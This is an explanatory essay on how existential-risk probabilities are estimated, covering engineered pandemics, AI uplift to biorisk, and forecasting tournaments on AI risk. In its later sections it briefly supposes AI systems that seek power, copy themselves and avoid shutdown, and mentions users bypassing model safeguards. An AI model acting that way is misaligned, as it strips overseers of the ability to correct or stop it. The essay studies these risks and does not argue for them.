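Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as easily lower an estimate as raise it. Doubt raises a tiny estimate because almost any alternative is higher, and it lowers a very high estimate because almost any alternative is lower. The collider example therefore doesn't support the conclusion some people draw from it, that being more uncertain about a risk should always make us more worried.

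The total always lies between the calculated figure and the fallback figure, so doubt about the model moves the estimate toward the fallback figure, whether that is higher or lower. Suppose a reader has 70% trust in the model behind Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate. Her estimate falls to 3.6% if she would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, and rises to 9.6% if she would otherwise put it at 20%. We can't determine which fallback figure is right just by calling AI "deeply uncertain".

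An event can be equally probable whether the model is right or wrong, in which case doubt about the model doesn't change the estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who enters a lottery with a billion players. Somebody may have rigged the lottery, but without a reason to think they rigged it in Bob's favour, his chance of winning is still one in a billion. A tiny probability is therefore not suspicious in itself. A safety report is different because its argument is the main reason for thinking the risk is so low.

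Critics also worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders differ from the pencil because people had proposed mechanisms by which they could cause a disaster. Harder cases arise when people invent far-fetched mechanisms to justify a demand. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recommends comparing such a hypothesis with others that have similar or greater expected effects before acting on it.

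Ord and colleagues' own argument could also be wrong. They suppose a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should therefore take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula corrects a calculation that was made assuming the argument behind it is sound. Many headline probabilities already include their author's doubts, so mixing them with a fallback figure may count the same doubt twice. Ord's 10% for AI is his overall judgement, and a superforecaster who answers 0.38% has presumably considered that she might be wrong. A reader can still trust Ord less than he trusts himself, but adjusting his figure for that reason means weighing his opinion against others.

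### Can anyone estimate the chance that a model is wrong?

Bostrom has argued that the final probability in a risk assessment must account for how prone the assessment is to error, and that this often dominates when a risk is unlikely but very serious. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and call this reasonable. But they think anyone who follows his advice must end up with a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is.

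Ord and colleagues concede nearly the same point in a footnote, writing that an argument can allow for errors in its parts, but that allowing for its own failure takes a further argument, which may also be flawed. They can answer part of the objection with evidence from outside the model. Retraction rates and dosing errors give a rough base rate for mistakes, which helps in estimating P(not A) but not the fallback figure. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what that figure should be.

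A decision may not need an exact fallback figure, though. The collider calculation started from an acceptable number of deaths and worked back to the highest tolerable fallback figure, 0.15%. Officials could then ask whether anyone had good grounds for believing the true figure was lower. This comparison is easier to argue about than an estimate nobody can make, but it works only when people agree on what losses are acceptable.

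Another reply, similar to Graves's defence of speculating about nuclear war, is that anyone who uses the report's one in a billion unadjusted has in effect set the chance of a flaw at zero, the one value that the history of science rules out. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the calculated number, but not for Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to adopt measures that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. A commenter on their essay asked why such measures shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

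In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defends using probabilities for rare and unique events and thinks they can be useful for policy. They can also show what someone is assuming. With the formula, a sceptic can ask the pessimist to defend her 50% trust separately from her 2% fallback figure.

### One number, a range, or a rating

**A single credence** is the most convenient way to report the result for a cost-benefit calculation, because you can multiply it directly by the number of lives at stake. But it doesn't show how easily the estimate could change. The reader at 48.5% would move to 95% if she became sure the pessimistic argument was sound, and to 2% if someone refuted it. Someone who is 48.5% confident that a slightly bent coin will land heads, based on thousands of tosses, would barely change that estimate after another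 hundred.

Ord puts the total existential risk over the coming century at one in six. *Extinction of the human species* reports his warning that his point estimates show only the right order of magnitude. A range one order of magnitude wide around one in six would run from about 5% to 53%, but newspapers usually quote only the single figure.

Giving an estimate as a range shows how uncertain it is. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), Rowe and Beard cite Barrett and colleagues' 90% range for accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia, from 0.001% to 7% a year. They complain that policymakers and journalists often reduce such ranges to one of the ends or the middle. Even the middle depends on the scale used. It is 3.5% on an ordinary scale and 0.08% on a logarithmic one, a difference of more than fortyfold.

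Rowe and Beard think that a high upper end is a reason not to ignore a risk, because it means that nobody has been able to rule out a serious danger. Other readers take a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything and the risk can be ignored. A high upper end is a good reason to investigate but a weaker reason for costly action, since someone who knows very little can put the upper end almost anywhere.

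A person can also leave part of her credence unassigned, which gives an imprecise probability. Beard and colleagues describe someone who thinks human adaptability supports a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving. The other 60% is unassigned, so the evidence is compatible with an extinction risk from 10% to 70%.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends something similar for AI. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. He calls the share of sides known to have a star Belief (one in six) and the share that could have one Plausibility (four in six). Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would put the probability of a star at one in three.

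An AI expert's 25% could similarly rest on very different amounts of evidence. She might have strong evidence on both sides, and assign 25% of her confidence to catastrophe and 75% to safety. Or she might assign only 0.1% to catastrophe and 0.3% to safety, and attribute the other 99.6% to ignorance. The ratio of catastrophe to safety is 1 to 3 in both cases, so Lohn's method gives a probability of 25% for each. He therefore wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

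Those questions are worth asking, but the calculation that follows is sensitive to its assumptions. Lohn combines the judgments of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and inconsistent results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

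Ranges also leave decisions open. If a safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 1%, an official can't tell from a range of 0.1% to 20% whether to adopt it. She needs a rule for choosing a point within the range, and a cautious official and a frugal one will choose different rules.

**A separate confidence rating** leaves the estimate unchanged and adds a judgement about the evidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses words such as "likely" for the probability of an outcome and a separate scale for confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts would rate poorly on both evidence and agreement. Under this system, the risk from a well-studied asteroid could be given as "one in ten million, high confidence" and the risk from AI as "10%, low confidence".

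This seems the best of the three for public use, because it separates disagreement about the risk from disagreement about the evidence. The main danger is that people will read "low confidence" as "low probability". It also can't replace the single credence in a calculation, so an official who multiplies 10% by eight billion lives gets the same answer whatever the rating.

### When is a better number worth the effort?

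Few estimates of existential risk come with much information about their uncertainty. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 hazards. They also rated ten methods of producing such estimates for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use by small research groups, and usefulness of the results.

Individual opinions scored "very low" for handling uncertainty, and ordinary surveys of experts, simple extrapolations and fault trees scored "low". The only two methods that scored "high" were adapting large scientific models, such as climate models, and using Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees to allow for causes that depend on one another. No source in the review had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

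Beard and colleagues think researchers fail to report their uncertainty more because they worry about their reputations than because uncertainty is hard to judge. Researchers fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look less credible, and that explaining their reasoning will expose its mistakes. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who had published opinions mentioned doing any.

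Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review in 2020. According to GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he noticed that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use. He also pointed out that an estimate has to cover both how likely a catastrophe is to begin and how severe it would be.

More radically, Baum argued that many decisions don't require an estimate of the risk. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Officials often decide without using probabilities, and may learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the estimate.

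Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, acknowledged a trade-off between quality and ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve on both. Writing down assumptions, for example, takes little time. They also stressed that the right kind of estimate depends on its purpose.

How much an estimate's accuracy matters depends on its purpose. The invented AI safety rule that would cost $1 billion was worth adopting at any extinction risk above 3 in a million, so an official unsure whether the risk was 0.1% or 10% would have no reason to pay for a better estimate. If the rule cost $3 trillion, the threshold would be about 0.9%, and the decision would depend on which figure was closer to the truth.

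## Why do estimates of extinction from engineered disease differ ten-thousandfold?

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives estimates of the risk of human extinction from engineered disease that differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The paper uses three methods because there is no record of such catastrophes to count. It takes one figure from a survey, calculates a range from the risk of laboratory accidents, and gets two more figures by extending the statistics of terrorism and war to attacks far deadlier than any in history.

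| Method | Chance of extinction per year | Per century | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants, 2008 (history) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,600) | about 2% | whatever the respondents had in mind |
| Laboratory pandemics | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 62.5 million to 1 in 1.25 million) | 0.00016% to 0.008% | a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic becomes an existential catastrophe |
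| Terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 700,000) | 0.014% | a casualty curve that holds up to 5 billion deaths |
| War | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 2 million) | 0.005% | a similar curve, and the share of such wars fought with disease |

The estimates differ partly because the survey covered every kind of engineered pandemic, while each calculation covers only some of the ways one could start. But the highest figures for laboratories, terrorism and war add up to only 2.7 in a million a year, about one-eightieth of the survey's estimate.

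### A number from a conference

In 2008 the organisers of an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answer for extinction from an engineered pandemic was 2%. A 98% chance of surviving 92 years means an annual risk of 1 − 0.98^(1/92), or about 2 in 10,000.

The survey has the advantage of asking directly about extinction, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the answers were probably subjective and unreliable. The survey was informal, didn't correct for who chose to respond, and gave participants no practice in estimating probabilities beforehand. The median also comes without any reasoning, and participants may have imagined different scenarios, such as a war between great powers or an attack by a lone terrorist.

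People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than other specialists. We can roughly check their estimate of extinction from a *natural* pandemic, 0.05% by 2100, against humanity's long survival. This record suggests that the risk from all natural causes is below about 0.11% a century, and perhaps below 0.01%. Unless modern life has made natural disease much more dangerous, their estimate was at or above the high end of what the record allows.

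The 2022 forecasting tournament had a similar problem. Its experts' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. About 42% of the experts reported ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people make reducing existential risk a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because people may have joined the movement after studying the evidence. Both groups still thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

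### From a laboratory pandemic to extinction

Some scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. A 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie build on that range in three steps:

1. Double it to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious a risk as accidents.
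2. Multiply by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.
3. Multiply by 1 in 10,000, the chance they give such a pandemic of becoming an existential catastrophe. This gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The final step, the 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic causes extinction, changes the result far more than the other two and has the least evidence behind it. The paper calls this figure "somewhat arbitrary", but also excessively conservative. Gryphon estimated that outbreaks of ordinary influenza from laboratories would kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Other researchers thought a modified pathogen could kill up to a billion, which would still leave more than seven billion alive. The 1 in 10,000 therefore has to be the chance of something much worse, such as a deliberate attempt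 to cause the greatest possible harm, or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

We can't tell from past pandemics whether the right figure is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If each pandemic had a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would still be 37%. Changing the figure to 1 in 100 would multiply the whole range by a hundred and bring its upper end within a factor of three of the survey's estimate.

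Even that change would not reconcile the lower end with the survey. At 0.016% a year, a laboratory pandemic would be less likely than extinction is in the survey (0.022% a year), so the model would fall short even if every such pandemic killed everyone. At the upper end, the model would match the survey if one in 36 laboratory pandemics killed everyone. Anyone who accepts both Gryphon's lower figure and the survey's 2% must think that most of the danger comes from something other than this kind of research, such as a weapons programme.

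### Stretching a casualty curve

Terrorist attacks and wars roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of casualties makes an event rarer by the same factor. If every attack causes at least one death, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is

*x*^(−*α*)

where *α*, the exponent, measures how quickly large attacks become rare. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie take an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research. An attack ten times as deadly is then about a third as common (10^−0.5 ≈ 0.32).

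They then apply the curve to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. The chance that an attack is this deadly is (5 billion)^−0.5, or 1 in 71,000. They assume one attack a year, and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculation for war uses 97 wars from 1820 to 1997 and an exponent of 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. It assumes that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for 10% of wars on this scale, and that 10% of those would end in extinction. The resulting risk of extinction is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

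Small changes in the exponent make a large difference to the terrorism estimate:

| Exponent | How much rarer an attack ten times as deadly is | Chance that an attack kills over 5 billion | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 1 in 7,600 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 1 in 660,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the chance of an attack that kills 5 billion people about ninefold, because (5 billion)^0.1 is 9.3. The same change lowers the share of attacks that kill more than ten people only from 32% to 25%, a difference that would take a long list of attacks to detect.

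The war data are better, but 97 cases still leave the exponent uncertain. Its standard error is approximately the exponent divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 0.41/√97 ≈ 0.04. Two standard errors either way give a range from 0.33 to 0.49. Across that range, the chance that a war kills 5 billion people varies more than thirtyfold, even if wars follow the power law exactly.

The power law can't be exactly right for very large events. With an exponent of 0.5, an attack that kills more than 80 billion people is a quarter as likely as one that kills more than 5 billion, although only about eight billion people exist. The curve has to bend somewhere, as Steinhardt's rule for historical catastrophes did, and nobody has data from the region where it bends. The largest terrorist attacks that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention in this context, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, injured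 thousands of people and killed 22. Proportionally, the gap between 22 deaths and 5 billion is larger than the gap between a single death and the worst attack on record.

The assumption of one attack a year is also generous. It comes from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats. The only fatal one was the 2001 anthrax letter attack in the United States, which killed five people. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the rate to one in about 42 years and the estimate to roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸. Including fatal chemical attacks would raise it again, but they are a poor guide to a pandemic because chemical weapons don't spread from person to person.

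### Are the calculations conservative?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie think their calculations probably understate the risk because statistics from the past leave out the development that worries them most. If biotechnology became cheap and easy enough, many more people could build advanced weapons, and defences might not keep up. They mention that the astronomer Martin Rees gives humanity about a 50% chance of going extinct, largely because of such technologies. They leave this possibility out of their figures because any number for it would rest on much more contentious arguments. (Rees's 50% may not even be about extinction, since others cite it as the chance that civilisation collapses this century.)

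They acknowledge that better vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance might also reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude, but they argue that uncertainty should not reassure anyone. As with the one-in-a-billion safety report, doubt tends to raise their calculated figures, though it could easily lower the survey's 2%. Someone who gives the survey a 10% chance of being right and the terrorism figure a 90% chance gets a risk of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. About 95% of that total comes from the survey, the source she trusts less.

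The label "conservative" seems fair for what the calculations omit, but less fair for some of their inputs. Counting hoaxes as attacks raises the result. Assuming a 10% chance of extinction after 5 billion deaths may also raise it, since at today's population more than three billion people would still be alive.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks prominent estimates of biological risk are too high. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their figures and that power-law estimates of this kind face "substantial difficulties". He also cites their results against Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century. Ord's estimate is about 240 times their highest calculated figure, which is for terrorism.

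Ord's case in *The Precipice* draws on laboratory escapes, the Soviet biological weapons programme with its 9,000 scientists, the falling cost of biotechnology, and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad accepts most of the history but sees no argument that leads from it to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that twenty years of Soviet work had produced nothing that would change the outcome of a battle. He also rejects the claim, made by Ord and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. He points out that Gryphon's thousand-page assessment didn't mention existential risk.

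He is just as sceptical of Ord's much lower figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000 over the century. He doubts anyone believes that 10,000 reruns of Covid would include even one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, a reader, replied that each rerun should instead draw a new natural pandemic, which might be far more lethal, since Covid killed well under 5% of the people it infected. Byrnes is right, and his point also applies to the 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory calculation, where nearly all the danger comes from outbreaks very unlike the typical one. But neither Byrnes nor Ord can say how rare the worst outbreaks are.

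Thorstad's appeal to expert opinion is weaker. He writes that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, but readers objected that he cited only a few specialists, and the tournament's experts gave a median estimate of 1%. His criticism shows that Ord has not established a risk of 1 in 30, but showing that the true figure is thousands of times lower would take a separate argument.

A second criticism concerns what the probabilities imply for spending. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose that $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from disease by one per cent of its current level, and that humanity would otherwise last more than a million years. Using the survey's 2%, saving a year of life then costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that people saved from a pandemic can still die out for another reason. If the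 total existential risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last only about five more centuries, and the cost rises to $50. If the money lowers the risk for just one century, the cost rises again, to $250. Replacing the survey's 2% with the lowest laboratory figure raises it to $3.1 million.

A person who thinks existential risk is high in every century therefore has less reason to pay for reducing any one part of it. This effect largely disappears if the danger is temporary, which is the question in the dispute over the time of perils. Either way, the effect changes how best to spend a biosecurity budget without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

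### Does AI change the risk?

The survey and the calculations predate ChatGPT. AI could raise the risk by giving untrained people some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Researchers have recently tried to measure that effect by asking forecasters and by running an experiment.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement and gives a comparable increase. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused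 by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI made the necessary skills more common among science students.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen their customers.

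Written tests may be a poor measure of what a beginner can do in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

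AI may still have helped. The people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

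The likelihood ratio is correspondingly small. Four successes with AI and five without are about 2.6 times more probable if AI makes no difference than if it doubles the success rate, using the underlying rate that best fits the results in each case. Someone who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely should still give a doubling more than a one-in-four chance. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the trial as a worst case. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer systems may help more. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

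The result did surprise the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast among 77 people was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Sixty-five of the forecasters also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 both before and after seeing the results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them.

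The 0.3% is also a reason to be careful with the earlier experts' 1.5%. AI had already matched the virologists when these forecasters answered, and their question covered a slightly wider event because it also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. Yet their median was the same as the earlier experts' baseline. The groups were different people, and some of the forecasters may not have known about the test result. But people asked to imagine a new capability may also overestimate how strongly they will react when it arrives.

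The forecasters would still have disagreed if the laboratory trial had found a much larger effect. When they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In their original answers, a quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. Parry and colleagues found that this range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results and one another's answers.

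None of this research covered extinction. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster also needs the probability that such an epidemic would end humanity. The laboratory calculation used 1 in 10,000, but that was a guess about global pandemics, so it is probably too high for an epidemic of this size. With that figure, a 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic implies a 3 × 10⁻⁷ annual risk of extinction, and 1.5% implies 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. AI could add more to the risk of extinction than these figures suggest if it helped skilled groups create something worse than any known disease, but a trial of beginners doing established laboratory work can't measure that. A sceptic who thinks that only one such epidemic in a billion would end humanity could accept the experts' 1.5% and still put the risk of extinction at about 1 in 70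 billion a year.

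## Have debate, track records and new evidence narrowed the gap?

After the biology trial, forecasters who saw the results and one another's answers moved closer together. They had a fresh measurement and a deadline only two years away. Forecasters of extinction have neither, but researchers have still tried to reduce their disagreement, first by paying them to be persuasive and then by having them talk for two months. The two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

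### Paying people to persuade

The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament had from June to October to change one another's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

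The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of accuracy on distant questions. It might be, but people also find it easier to predict answers similar to their own, and about half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were low.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Most of his dozen or so teammates were anonymous. Another doubted that written threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. A reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might also make them more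 willing to believe in extinction, but nobody tested their personalities.

People who gave a high estimate of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease. This would be odd if each estimate rested on evidence about its own hazard, since knowing how companies train AI systems doesn't help predict whether Russia and the United States will go to war. The most likely explanation is that people start every question from a general prior about how dangerous the world is.

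The gaps between the groups fit this explanation better than the institute's summary suggests. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI (3% against 0.38%) and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). Only engineered disease stands out, with a ratio of 100. In the summary, which measures the gaps in percentage points, the two groups are furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

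A general prior is not necessarily a bias, because all three extinction questions depend partly on how hard it is to kill the last few million people. Someone who thinks that is nearly impossible should give low answers to all three. The correlation could also come from habits with numbers, since a person who is comfortable writing "one in a million" will probably do so more than once. In either case, an argument about AI alone would address only part of the disagreement between the two sides.

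### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. All had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and they stood out for the quality of their written reasoning. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the initial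 gap is not evidence about AI researchers or forecasters in general.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind.

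Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Ord's and did not include an unshakeable tyranny. It covered only extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
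|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Little of this modest convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. They would presumably have noticed that without the project. One of the six did cite a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell while its median rose.

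The disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The ratio is much smaller, but the two sides still disagreed about the chance that most people alive will be killed.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. The simplest is that people hadn't absorbed the arguments. After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to take them in, since they had only a couple of months and a dozen other questions to work on.

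The 2023 project is evidence against this. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Sceptics could explain the concerned side's argument that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being switched off (instrumental convergence). Concerned participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that elaborate theories about the future have a poor record.

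Each group's account of the other's case still left out an important argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version of the list omitted it. This matters because an estimate can move from a few per cent to well over half depending on whether people list what must go wrong or what must go right. The concerned group, in turn, omitted the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon, which turned out to be close to the centre of the disagreement. The survey asked for only three arguments per side, so people may have understood points they didn't write down.

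### Looking for a question that would settle it

If the two sides understood each other, perhaps they disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. They would then converge as events proved one side right. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes and turned the most promising into questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of AI risk if it happened.

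The question that did most to close the gap was about METR, an organisation (then called ARC Evals) that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down? Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how little the answer would help:

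1. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart.
2. If METR finds these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. They would be about 30 points apart.
3. If METR doesn't, Blake would go to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, about 19 points apart.
4. Blake gives a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Pooling the two with the geometric mean of odds gives 22%.
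5. The expected gap is therefore about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points.

On average, learning the answer would bring their estimates about one percentage point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement with a logarithmic formula, put the reduction at about 5%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the case where nothing alarming is found and Yael becomes a little less worried. If something alarming were found, their estimates would move further apart in percentage points.

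Results for other pairs varied. The question about METR was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. For one pair, resolving it would remove 23% of their disagreement, and for some others it would increase the disagreement.

A small figure isn't by itself a sign of stubbornness. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimates on average, because if they did, they should change those estimates now. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to someday putting it at 1%. But people with consistent beliefs can still disagree about a question whose answer would bring their estimates together. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, and both say they would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about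 how likely that growth is, so by 2030 their estimates will almost match. The project looked for a disagreement of this kind and didn't find one.

The medians for several of the other questions show why:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: AI risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: AI risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
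| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

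For each side, the most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. For sceptics these peers were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were alignment researchers. Sceptics mostly wouldn't care what alignment researchers concluded. One explained that these researchers hadn't convinced him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their views. Deferring to peers is reasonable if they are good judges, but it means relying on people who already agree with you.

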